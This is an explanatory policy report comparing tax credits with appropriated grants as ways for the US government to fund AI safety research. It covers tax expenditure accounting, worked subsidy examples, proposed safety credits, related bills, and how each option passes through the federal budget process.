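# Tax Credits or Appropriated Grants for AI Safety Research: Budget Visibility, Survival and Growth

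## What is a tax expenditure, and how does a credit differ from a grant?

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. It includes training methods that make models behave more reliably, tests for dangerous abilities, and techniques for monitoring and controlling systems in use.

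A government can support AI safety research by paying for it directly or by collecting less tax from those who do it. To fund grants, the legislature appropriates a sum, and an agency awards grants from it. To create a tax credit, the legislature writes the credit into standing law, and any company that does qualifying research subtracts it from its tax bill. Most US experience with such credits comes from the research credit, a federal credit for business research of all kinds under Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code. Congress created it in 1981 as a temporary measure and made it permanent in 2015. A safety credit, which would apply only to spending on AI safety research, could use many of the same rules and procedures.

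US budget law classes a credit of this kind as a tax expenditure. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974, as quoted in the U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*, defines tax expenditures as "revenue losses attributable to provisions of the federal tax laws" that allow "a special exclusion, exemption, or deduction from gross income" or provide "a special credit, a preferential rate of tax, or a deferral of tax liability." An exclusion leaves a type of income, such as employer-paid health insurance, out of the calculation of taxable income. A deferral lets the taxpayer pay later. The word "special" excludes ordinary deductions. Companies deduct wages, for example, but nobody regards that as a subsidy, because an income tax normally lets businesses subtract their costs.

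### Origin of the concept

Before the 1940s, the income tax raised only a small part of US federal revenue. Congress increased it sharply to help pay for the Second World War, which also made every exemption and deduction more expensive, and by the 1950s and 1960s their number had become a concern. Stanley Surrey, then Assistant Secretary of the Treasury for Tax Policy, named them "tax expenditures" in 1967. The tax scholar Kleinbard cites Surrey's speech to the Money Marketeers on 15 November of that year, "The U.S. Income Tax System -- the Need for a Full Accounting". *Advancing Scrutiny* (Gravelle 2023) recounts that Surrey released the first estimates of tax expenditures in 1968. The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), the congressional staff that estimates the cost of tax provisions, published its own in 1972, and the 1974 Act required the President to list tax expenditures in the budget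 documents.

Surrey called these provisions expenditures because they substitute for spending. Steuerle, in *The Importance Of Stanley Surrey's Tax Legacy*, gives the example of alternative energy, where a tax credit differs very little from direct government spending because both use public revenue for the same policy goal. If the accounts include only the direct spending, they understate what the government does for alternative energy.

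Official bodies still compare tax expenditures with spending. The Office of Management and Budget's *Tax Expenditure Estimates*, a chapter of the President's 2027 budget, describes them as alternatives to direct spending and regulation. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Estimates of Federal Tax Expenditures for Fiscal Years 2023-2027* (2023) compares them more narrowly with entitlements, the spending programmes that pay everyone who meets the conditions in the law. A research credit is more like an entitlement than a grant. An agency with $50 million for grants stops once it has awarded that amount, whereas a credit without a cap goes to every company that qualifies.

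### Credits, deductions and expensing

The US corporate tax rate is 21%. A deduction reduces a company's taxable income, so a $10 million deduction saves the company $2.1 million. A credit reduces the tax itself, so a $10 million credit saves $10 million.

A company must spend far more than $10 million on research to earn a $10 million credit. The regular research credit equals 20% of a company's qualifying spending above a base amount. By law, the base must be at least half of current qualifying spending, and nearly all companies are at that minimum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). For them, the credit equals 10% of qualifying spending, so earning $10 million takes $100 million of research. Companies may instead choose the alternative simplified credit, which equals 14% of qualifying spending above half the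 average of the previous three years. A company with level spending gets 7% and needs about $143 million of research to earn the same $10 million.

How a company can use its credit depends on how much tax it owes. Suppose it earns a $10 million credit in a year when its tax bill is $4 million. If the credit is refundable, the company pays no tax and the government sends it the remaining $6 million in cash. The research credit is not refundable. It belongs to a group of business credits that, leaving aside minimum taxes, can offset only the first $25,000 of a company's tax and three-quarters of the rest. The company could therefore use about $3 million at once. It could carry the other $7 million back one year or forward up to twenty, according to the Congressional Research Service, after which any unused credit would expire. During its first five years with any gross receipts, a start-up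 with receipts of no more than $5 million can also use up to $500,000 of the credit a year against the payroll tax it owes as an employer.

Universities and charities, which do some AI safety research, generally pay no income tax, so a credit that only reduces income tax does not benefit them directly. They can instead receive a grant, or a contract from a company that claims the credit.

Expensing is a third form of tax relief, which lets a company deduct its research costs sooner. Research often pays off over several years, and a tax system could require companies to spread the deduction over the same period. With $10 million of research and a five-year spread, the company would deduct $2 million and save $420,000 in tax each year. Under expensing, it deducts the whole $10 million and saves $2.1 million in the first year. The total saving is the same, but it is worth more when it comes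 sooner. At an interest rate of 5%, the five instalments have a present value of about $1.91 million, so expensing is worth about $190,000 more to the company.

### The same subsidy as a grant and as a credit

A credit and a grant of the same size can leave a company with the same amount of money. The table shows a company that has $200 million of income before research costs and spends $100 million on research, all of which it deducts. It compares three cases: no subsidy, a taxable grant of $10 million, and a research credit of $10 million. With the credit, the research deduction falls by $10 million, because a company cannot legally deduct costs that the credit has already covered.

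| $ million | No subsidy | Taxable grant | Research credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before research | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Grant | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Research deduction | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Taxable income | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Tax at 21% | 21 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tax paid | 21 | 23.1 | 13.1 |
| Cash left after research and tax | 79 | 86.9 | 86.9 |

Either way, the subsidy leaves the company $7.9 million better off at the treasury's expense. A company may also keep the full deduction and take a 21% smaller credit, which is again worth $7.9 million.

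The equality depends on tax rules that Congress has changed before. The 2017 tax law required companies to deduct research costs over five years instead of immediately, starting in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also removed, perhaps by accident, the rule that reduces the deduction by the credit. Under those rules, a $10 million credit was worth the full $10 million, although companies had to wait longer for their deductions. The 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, restored both the immediate deduction and the rule that reduces it by the credit. The equality would also fail if the law exempted a grant from tax, because the grant would then be worth more than $7.9 million.

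A grant and a tax credit can provide the same amount of cash but still differ in other ways. An agency awards grants by comparing proposals, and it can pay before the work begins. A company claims a credit on its tax return after choosing the project itself and spending the money. As the Congressional Research Service points out, companies choose research for the profit they expect from it. The value to everyone else varies from project to project. This matters for safety research because much of the benefit may go to people who never buy the company's products. A grant also needs an appropriation, usually every year, while a credit continues under standing law.

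### Exceptions to what?

The main technical objection to the concept is that analysts can measure a "special" provision only against a hypothetical tax system without it. The U.S. Treasury acknowledges that the 1974 Act did not specify this baseline and that deciding what counts as an exception is "a matter of judgment". McBride, writing for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, observes that what counts as "normal" is subjective and that Treasury and JCT often disagree about it, though each is fairly consistent from year to year.

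Treasury uses two baselines. Both start from a comprehensive income tax, under which a person's income is everything they consume in a year plus the change in their wealth, and both depart from it for practical reasons. For example, a comprehensive income tax would tax a shareholder each year on the rise in a share's price, but under both baselines the gain is taxed only when the shareholder sells. The "normal tax baseline" is closer to a comprehensive income tax, while the "reference tax law baseline" is closer to existing law. Under the reference tax law baseline, a provision counts as a tax expenditure only if it is a special exception to a general rule and serves a purpose much as a spending programme would.

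The two baselines treat the expensing of research differently. Under the normal baseline, the U.S. Treasury assumes that every research project succeeds and has a useful life of five years. Companies should therefore spread the deduction over five years, and letting them take it immediately is a subsidy. Under the reference baseline, Treasury treats immediate deduction as an ordinary rule, because it is often hard to tell whether a project has succeeded or how long its results will last. Expensing then costs nothing. JCT follows the normal baseline here and, according to the Congressional Research Service, estimates the cost at $104.1 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

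Treasury counts the whole research credit as a tax expenditure under either baseline, because both tax the returns on all investments alike and contain no credits for particular activities. A safety credit would almost certainly count as one too. The objection about baselines is serious for deductions and matters of timing, but it has little force against a payment that a company earns by doing what the statute names.

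A second objection is a matter of principle that better accounting cannot settle. Critics of Surrey's concept say that a government does not spend money it never collects. In their view, calling a tax break an "expenditure" implies that all income belongs to the state until it lets the people who earned it keep some. Defenders reply that other taxpayers have to make up the difference for a targeted tax break, now or later, just as they do for a grant.

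The US Supreme Court split five to four over a version of this question in 2011, in *Arizona Christian School Tuition Organization v. Winn*. Arizona gave a tax credit for donations to groups that paid tuition at private schools, many of them religious, and some taxpayers sued. The majority ruled that they had no standing because a credit leaves money with the donor, whereas an appropriation would take it from the objectors. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that cash grants and targeted tax breaks serve the same government objective.

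The disagreement is weaker for some provisions than for others. When a refundable credit exceeds the tax due, the government pays the excess by cheque and the budget records it as an outlay. Most of the earned income tax credit, for low-paid workers, is paid this way. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *7 key charts on tax breaks* puts the refundable part at $56 billion in 2025, or 84% of the total. At the other extreme is a general cut in tax rates, which even Surrey's followers do not count as a tax expenditure. The research credit is somewhere in between. A company that owes no tax gets no cheque, which supports the critics' view. But two companies with the same profits pay different amounts of tax because one did research that Congress wanted to encourage, and it is hard to describe that as simply letting people keep what they earn.

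### The total, and what repeal would raise

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026* totals JCT's estimates at $2.3 trillion for fiscal 2026 and $11.7 trillion for the five years from 2025 to 2029. The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, notes that the 2026 total is more than all discretionary spending. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, projects federal outlays of $7.4 trillion and revenues of $5.6 trillion in 2026.

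Households receive most of the relief directly. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, about $2.0 trillion of the $2.2 trillion for 2025 came through the individual income tax and $264 billion through the corporate tax. The largest items are retirement saving, lower rates on dividends and capital gains, and employer health insurance. The largest corporate tax expenditure, however, is for research, with the credit and expensing together costing $74 billion in 2025.

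JCT calculates each tax expenditure on the assumption that taxpayers would behave the same way without it, so the $2.3 trillion total doesn't show how much Congress could raise by abolishing all these provisions. For a research credit, this means assuming that companies would do just as much research after its repeal, although the credit is meant to make them do more. When Congress considers an actual repeal, JCT prepares a separate revenue estimate that allows for changes in behaviour. JCT explains that this estimate also includes effects on other taxes and delays in payment, which the tax expenditure figures leave out.

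The provisions also interact, so adding them up gives the wrong answer even if nobody changes their behaviour. The company in the table pays $13.1 million in tax. If Congress repealed only the credit, the company would regain its full deduction and pay $21 million, an increase of $7.9 million. If Congress kept the credit but spread the deduction over five years, the company would pay about $28.2 million in the first year, an increase of $15.1 million. The two increases add up to $23 million, but doing both at once would raise the first-year tax by $24.7 million. In other cases the combined effect is smaller than the sum. The U.S. Treasury therefore publishes no grand total.

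Small provisions can be left without a published cost estimate. In its 2023 report, the Joint Committee on Taxation listed provisions that cost less than $250 million over five years by name only, having raised the threshold from $50 million. A safety credit that cost $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years, would have been listed without an estimate. Treasury's threshold is far lower, at roughly $5 million in any one year.

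Finally, Congress might repeal a tax expenditure but keep supporting the same activity in another way. If it repealed a research credit and spent the revenue on research grants, the budget might gain nothing. JCT does not account for such replacements in its estimates.

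## What tax credits for AI safety research have been proposed?

The most specific proposal for a safety credit is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote for Congress in March 2025. Companies would get a credit equal to 25% of their spending on qualifying research. Two law professors at the University of Alabama, Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, have proposed a broader scheme that includes a safety credit. Both proposals are based on the view that AI companies spend too little on safety because they earn money by making their systems more capable, while much of the benefit of safer systems goes to other people.

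ARI's example is OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, which would study how to control AI systems more capable than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and the team's two leaders resigned.

### ARI's 25% credit

ARI lists eight areas of qualifying research: governance, security against attacks, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. Some of these have little to do with preventing serious harm. For example, a team studying how office workers use a chatbot could describe its work as human-AI collaboration.

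To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before and publish its findings, although it could redact details for security reasons. It would also need a public "Responsible Scaling Policy", a document explaining how it will assess and control the risks of its models as they become more capable. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit and could consult other agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), about definitions. The credit would end after ten years, which ARI considers long enough for companies to plan and a good time for Congress to review the results.

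ARI does not state an overall cap or estimate the cost. If companies' qualifying research grew from $1 billion to $4 billion a year, the credits they could claim would grow from $250 million to $1 billion without Congress having to vote on the increase.

### The "Matrix" example

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a post explaining ARI's proposal, Haykel gives the example of a fictional AI developer, Matrix, that has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Applying the 25% rate to that spending gives $10 million. Haykel calls this "the tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which would make it a deduction. The table compares that reading with a true credit.

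| $ million | No incentive | $10 million of income exempt | $10 million credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable income | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Tax at 21% | 210 | 207.9 | 210 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tax paid | 210 | 207.9 | 200 |
| Saving | 0 | 2.1 | 10 |

The exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million, or 5.25% of its qualifying spending. A true credit would save it $10 million, or $7.9 million if Congress also reduced the research deduction by the amount of the credit, as it does for the existing research credit. ARI probably means a true credit, since both the memo and the post call the incentive a 25% tax credit. A bill would have to specify which one applies, because a true credit could be worth almost five times as much as the exemption.

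*Tax incentives for AI safety*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an extra deduction rather than a credit. A company would deduct a safety researcher's salary as usual and then deduct another 50% of it. For a salary of $200,000, the extra deduction would be $100,000 and would save $21,000 in tax, or 10.5% of the salary.

None of these versions would immediately help a developer that makes a loss and owes no tax. Haykel therefore suggests that the credit could be refundable, or that such a developer could transfer it to another company. Haykel leaves out the ten-year sunset.

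### More than last year's spending

ARI's requirement that spending exceed the previous year's could mean two things. A company that spends more than it did last year could get 25% of everything it spends, or 25% of the increase alone. Suppose Matrix spent $36 million in the year before the credit began, and its spending then rose and fell slightly.

| $ million | Qualifying spending | Credit on all spending above a threshold | Credit on the increase alone |
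|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 36 | – | – |
| Year 1 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 44 | 11 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 46 | 11.5 | 1 |
| Total | | 32.5 | 3 |

Haykel applies the 25% rate to all $40 million, which is consistent with treating the requirement as a threshold. But Haykel also says the requirement makes the credit reward new investment instead of subsidising existing investment, which is true only if the credit applies just to the increase. With a threshold credit, Matrix would receive $10 million in Year 1 for adding $4 million of research.

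The threshold also creates a cliff. If Matrix spent exactly $36 million in Year 1, it would get nothing, and one more dollar of spending would earn it a $9 million credit. In Year 3 it spends more than it did in Year 1 and still gets nothing, because it spent so much in Year 2. A company would do best to raise its spending slightly every year and avoid large one-off projects.

A credit on only the increase in spending costs much less but is a weak incentive. If Matrix spends an extra $1 million this year, it earns an extra $250,000 in credit. But the $1 million also raises next year's base, so if Matrix's spending is still growing then, it loses $250,000 of credit. In that case, its only gain is a year's use of the money, worth about $12,000 at 5% interest.

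Under both versions, a company that spends a steady $40 million a year gets nothing. If it alternates between $30 million and $50 million, its average spending is the same, but every second year it gets a credit of $12.5 million under the threshold version or $5 million under the version based on the increase. The alternative simplified version of the research credit avoids much of this problem because a company with level spending still gets something.

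### The orphan drug model

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the *SMU Law Review*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from developers of unsafe systems and use the money for public safety initiatives. They estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times as much in capabilities as in safety.

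The proposal has changed since its first draft, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). The draft also included escalating tax penalties for companies that failed to meet safety standards, while the published abstract mentions only the recapture of tax benefits. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, reports that the authors expected companies to lobby against the penalties and for weaker standards.

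Recapture would combine the two ways of funding research. The Treasury would collect the money through the tax system, but an agency could award it as grants only after Congress appropriated it or passed a law dedicating it to grants. The funding would also be unreliable, since it would arrive only after a developer's system had proved unsafe.

The research credit is modeled on the orphan drug credit, which Congress created in 1983 for companies that test drugs for rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that drug companies already had plenty of money in 1983, and that the credit changed which drugs they spent it on. He thinks AI companies are in the same position. By his account, OpenAI gave its superalignment team only 1% to 2% of its computing power instead of the promised 20%. A credit could affect where a research director puts the next group of engineers or cluster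 of processors.

Arbel points to the hundreds of orphan drugs that regulators have approved since 1983. The credit is not solely responsible for them, because the Orphan Drug Act also gives the maker of an approved drug seven years of exclusive rights to sell it for that disease. An AI company that publishes a safety technique, as ARI would require, gets no such protection from competitors. Congress also halved the rate of the orphan drug credit in 2017 after years of rising costs. Eyal-Cohen seems to have doubts about the drug companies' gains, as *CV Mirit Eyal 2026* (Eyal, 2026) lists a paper in progress with S. Shine Tu called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall".

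Orphan drugs are also much easier to identify than safety research. The law generally defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs qualify. There is no comparable test for whether a research project makes AI safer. According to Narotzki, the proposal acknowledges this and would begin with broad categories of spending that the IRS can verify, such as alignment research and tests of how a system withstands attacks, then refine them as the field develops.

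Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a subsidy is that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. He answers that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work and risk their reputations. His answer does not address relabelling, where a company collects the credit by describing some of the capabilities research it had already planned as safety research. The risk to its reputation would be small, because tax returns are confidential. ARI's requirement to publish findings would help, since outside researchers could at least see what the company had done.

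Arbel would also give customers a tax credit for buying AI services with a safety certificate, for example 10% of the price. This credit could influence foreign developers that sell in the United States, but it would subsidise purchases, which may be far larger than spending on safety research. If customers bought $50 billion of certified services in a year, a 10% credit would cost $5 billion.

### Would a credit be easier to pass, and to adjust?

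Arbel argues that Congress does not want to impose rules on AI companies but might be willing to reward them. Senators could vote for a credit without having to defend restrictions on US companies. Axios similarly reported in March 2025 that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation and would probably find financial incentives easier to accept.

By autumn 2026 the politics had changed. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI wanted compulsory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluations before companies deploy their models. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported the same day that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. In October, Anthropic proposed its own law that would require testing and independent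 evaluation of the most powerful models, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (New Vision, 2026).

Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act but agreed little on what to do, so a credit might still pass before a mandate. Arbel thinks a credit and a mandate would work well together, because subsidised research could help regulators decide what to require. But if Congress made safety testing compulsory and also gave a credit for it, the treasury would be paying companies to obey the law.

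A tax break for AI companies would also have opponents. Ramzanali (2026) argues in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that favourable tax rules already help to fund the AI boom, and lists making data centres ineligible for federal tax preferences as one option. Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee favour a simple tax code with low rates and warn that targeted provisions can transfer money to established companies with political influence. A safety credit would go mainly to a few large developers, so it could face both objections.

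Arbel also claims that policymakers could easily adjust the subsidy, reducing it if AI progress stalls and increasing it if progress continues. But Congress would have to pass a new tax law to raise a credit from 25% to 35%. If it did nothing, the rate would stay at 25%. Congress can double or halve a grant programme by changing a figure in the yearly appropriation bill, which it has to consider anyway.

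Congress changes research incentives, but the timing may have little to do with the research. For example, a requirement to spread deductions for domestic research costs over five years took effect in 2022, and Congress did not undo it until 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Fixing the R&D Tax Code Blunder Isn’t a Victory, It’s a Reset*, an opinion article, complains that research incentives have been temporary and negotiable since 2017, after decades of relative stability.

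The cost of an uncapped credit automatically rises and falls with company spending. But that spending depends on companies' finances as well as on how dangerous their models are. In a downturn, a company might cut its safety staff, which would shrink its credit. Congress could let the Treasury update the definition of qualifying research, much as Arbel suggests updating the certification rules for his consumer credit once or twice a year. That would keep the definition current without changing the rate.

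### Overlap with the research credit

Companies can already claim the research credit for much of their safety work. To qualify under Section 41, the work must use experiments to resolve a technical uncertainty, rely on a field such as engineering or computer science, and aim to improve the function, performance, reliability or quality of a product or process. Compute Law Blog notes that building a custom machine learning model often meets these conditions. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or developing a monitor that detects when an AI agent disobeys its instructions, would often meet them too.

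Qualifying costs include researchers' wages, supplies, rented computing and part of what a company pays contractors. Section 41 excludes research abroad, social science, routine data collection and research after commercial production begins. Much of the work in ARI's alignment and security categories could therefore already qualify, but most governance research would not.

The government does not record any of this as support for AI safety. The form for claiming the credit has lines for wages, supplies and other costs, but none for safety research. *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, puts the combined tax savings from the research deduction and the research credit at more than $100 billion in 2021. Nobody can tell from that total how much supported AI safety.

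If all of Matrix's $40 million qualified for the regular research credit at the usual 10%, Matrix would get $4 million, or about $3.2 million after the reduction in its deduction. That is more than the $2.1 million it would save from Haykel's tax-exempt portion. A true safety credit would pay $10 million before the same adjustment. ARI says its credit should complement existing research incentives but doesn't specify whether a company could claim both for the same spending. If it could, Matrix would get $14 million. The law doesn't let a company count the same costs toward both the orphan drug credit and the research credit. Under a similar rule, the safety credit would add $6 million to what Matrix could already claim.

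The existing credit does little to change a company's priorities, because it makes safety and capabilities research cheaper by the same percentage. After the deduction and a 10% credit, $1 million of either costs about $711,000. A 25% credit for safety research would lower its cost by another 17%, to about $593,000. That might decide a close choice between two projects, but it seems unlikely to greatly change the priorities of a company that spends a hundred times more on capabilities than on safety.

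### Bills in Congress

ARI first tried to get its credit into the 2025 budget reconciliation package, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The package became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which did not include a safety credit. As of early December 2026, no member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill for one.

Two other AI-related tax credits proposed in the House would pay for training, not safety research. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in February, would create a credit for training workers to use AI. It would cover 30% of an employer's training costs, up to $2,500 per employee each year, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. The American Leadership in AI Act, which Ted Lieu sponsors, includes a 50% credit for cybersecurity training.

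Proposals for grants have got slightly further than those for tax credits. According to congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*, a bill that Kevin Kiley introduced in December 2025 would direct the National Academy of Sciences to design a programme of grants for safe AI research. The academy would have a year to send Congress a proposal, a budget and a timetable, and Congress would still have to fund the grants. Cory Booker's AI Grand Challenges Act would let the National Science Foundation offer prizes of at least $1 million for work in various fields, possibly including AI safety and transparency. Lieu's bill would authorise $10 million in fiscal 2027 for a centre at NIST that would develop technical measures of AI safety.

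## How does each subsidy pass through the US budget?

Suppose Congress wanted to spend about $100 million a year on AI safety research. It could give the money to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to award as grants. Or it could create a tax credit for safety research that cost about the same. Congress would have to vote on the grant money every year but on the credit only once.

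### A grant, from authorisation to award

Congress usually begins with an authorisation, a law that sets up a programme and often names a sum for it. Ted Lieu's bill for a centre at NIST is an example. Congress provides the money later, through an appropriation, and may provide much less than it authorised. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years, an average of $16.2 billion a year, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, writes that NSF got the new mission the act promised but not the new money.

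The President then sends Congress a budget request. It is due in early February, but the request for fiscal 2027 arrived on 3 April. *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of that request from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), proposes $660 billion for all appropriated programmes outside defence, 10% less than in 2026. Each agency also sends Congress a detailed plan. Congress can ignore the request, but its committees start from it.

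Congress then sets a total for appropriations, normally in a budget resolution, and the Appropriations Committee in each chamber divides it among twelve subcommittees. Each subcommittee writes one bill and must stay within its share. The bill that funds NSF also funds NASA, the Justice Department and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the Census Bureau. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the total for that bill at $81.06 billion. The committee gave the Census Bureau substantial extra money to prepare for the 2030 census, which left less for the other agencies. A senator who wanted $100 million for AI safety grants would have to take it from something else in the bill, such as a space mission or other NSF research.

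*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the next steps. The subcommittees usually hold hearings to question agency officials about their plans and last year's spending. Other members of Congress can ask for a specific sum for a specific programme. The subcommittee's chair drafts a bill, which the subcommittee, the full committee and the whole chamber can each amend. The House and Senate must then agree on one text, which the President signs or vetoes.

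The resulting act gives NSF a few large sums, each for a stated purpose and period. Much of the detail, such as how much to spend on AI safety, may appear only in the committee's written report. Agencies tend to follow these reports, though the reports are legally binding only if the act incorporates them.

NSF can now invite proposals, have experts review them and choose the winners. When it makes an award, it "obligates" the money, which means it commits the government to pay. The Treasury pays later, as the researchers spend. An agency may not obligate more than Congress appropriated and, with limited exceptions, may not refuse to obligate the money. Once the stated period ends, the agency can't use any remaining money for new awards.

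### Stopgaps, shutdowns and withheld money

Congress often fails to finish its spending bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins. It can then pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies at about last year's funding level and prevents them from starting new programmes. Fiscal 2027 began under a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A new programme of safety grants would therefore have lost at least ten weeks of its first year. An existing one could continue, but NSF might hold back on new awards until it knew its budget for the year.

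If Congress passes neither a full bill nor a stopgap, NSF shuts down, sending most of its staff home and halting proposal reviews and new awards. Researchers can generally keep working with money NSF has already obligated, so a short shutdown harms applicants more than existing projects. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days.

Congress can also cancel money it has already appropriated (a rescission). Under a 1974 law, the President may propose a rescission and withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers it. In June 2025 the administration proposed cancelling $9.4 billion, mostly foreign aid and public broadcasting funds. Congress passed the Rescissions Act in July, and OMB describes it as the first stand-alone rescission law since 1992.

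On 28 August 2025 the administration proposed to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The fiscal year would end in 33 days, so the money could expire before the 45 days ran out, even if Congress never voted. Critics call this a "pocket rescission" and consider it illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the lawsuit continued. If the same tactic worked for research, a President could propose cancelling grants in late summer and let their funding expire without a vote in Congress.

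### A credit, from score to standing law

A safety credit would instead go through the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, which write tax law. Neither has to fit the credit into the $81.06 billion that NSF shares with NASA and the Census Bureau, so the people who decide on the credit may never compare it with other ways of funding research.

Before Congress votes, JCT estimates how much revenue the credit would lose. According to 2018 CBO testimony published by the House Budget Committee Democrats, estimates for tax and mandatory spending bills cover ten years, while those for bills that authorise appropriated programmes typically cover five. A safety credit with a steady cost of $100 million a year would therefore be scored at $1 billion over ten years.

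Congress is supposed to offset that cost. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 requires that new tax cuts and new mandatory spending, taken together, do not increase the deficit. OMB adds up the cost of each year's laws on two scorecards, averaged over five and ten years. The safety credit would add $100 million to every year of the ten-year scorecard. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when the session ends, the President must order cuts in mandatory programmes to cover it.

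In practice, Congress cancels the debt. According to OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), laws enacted in 2025 put $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion a year on the ten-year one. The funding act that ended the shutdown in November then reset both scorecards to zero. No President has had to order cuts under the 2010 law.

Even a strictly enforced rule would apply only to new legislation. If the yearly cost of the safety credit later rose from $100 million to $400 million because companies did more qualifying research, the increase would not appear on the scorecards. NSF would lose no money as a direct result, but the deficit would be $300 million larger.

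### Which automatic cuts reach a credit?

One set of automatic cuts, called sequestration, does take effect every year. It cancels part of the government's mandatory spending. Congress set it up in 2011 and has repeatedly extended it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026) estimates that about three-quarters of mandatory spending is exempt. Medicare loses 2%, and most other non-exempt programmes outside defence lose 5.7%.

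Sequestration applies to spending, so these cuts don't affect the existing research credit, which only reduces the tax a company pays. A refundable credit is more exposed because the part paid in cash counts as spending. The Treasury Department's *Mandatory Funding Levels* lists such payments as "tax direct spending" and puts them at about $231 billion for fiscal 2027.

The law exempts refundable credits that go to individuals from automatic spending cuts, but many payments to companies and other organisations are not exempt. OMB (2026) calculated that certain cash payments for clean energy credits would total $7.8 billion in fiscal 2027 and be cut by $444 million, or 5.7%. If a company had a $10 million refundable safety credit and a $4 million tax bill, it would receive the remaining $6 million in cash, and a 5.7% cut would reduce that payment by $342,000. Congress could prevent this by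 exempting the credit.

### What happens when a subsidy expires?

Scorekeepers compare a renewal with a baseline in which most tax provisions end on schedule. If a safety credit costing $100 million a year were about to expire, a ten-year extension would have a score of $1 billion, just as the original law did.

The rules are more generous to many spending programmes. CBO must assume that most mandatory programmes costing more than $50 million a year will continue, even if they expire under current law. If the $100 million went to a mandatory grant programme of this type, renewing it unchanged would cost nothing relative to the baseline. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) reports that this assumption added $1.8 trillion of spending to its January 2025 projections for the following decade, including $1.1 trillion for food assistance. CBO usually also publishes the cost relative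 to current law, but the budget rules use the smaller number.

There are exceptions for both taxes and spending. The baseline assumes that expiring excise taxes will continue if they pay into a trust fund, such as the one for highways. It also assumes that some newer mandatory programmes will expire. *The Better Budget Process Initiative*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), explains that the Budget Committees and OMB decide, in consultation with CBO, whether to assume that a new programme will continue. CRFB wants Congress to treat temporary tax breaks and temporary spending consistently.

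A third rule applies to appropriated grants. CBO takes the current year's appropriation and increases it with inflation, as if Congress would keep funding the programme. This makes the long-term projections more realistic but does not give the programme any money, so next year's $100 million still has to fit within the subcommittee's total.

### The Senate's "current policy" baseline

The rule for expiring tax provisions became a major issue in 2025, when most of the individual tax cuts from 2017 were about to expire. Republicans wanted to make them permanent through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But according to Brookings' *What are budget baselines*, the Senate's Byrd Rule bars a reconciliation bill from increasing the deficit beyond the ten-year budget window, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Under the usual "current law" baseline, Republicans would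 have had to pay for the tax cuts after the tenth year or let them expire again.

Congress set the 2001 tax cuts to expire in 2010, which avoided an objection under the Byrd Rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* (2026). The same scoring pressures helped keep the research credit temporary for decades.

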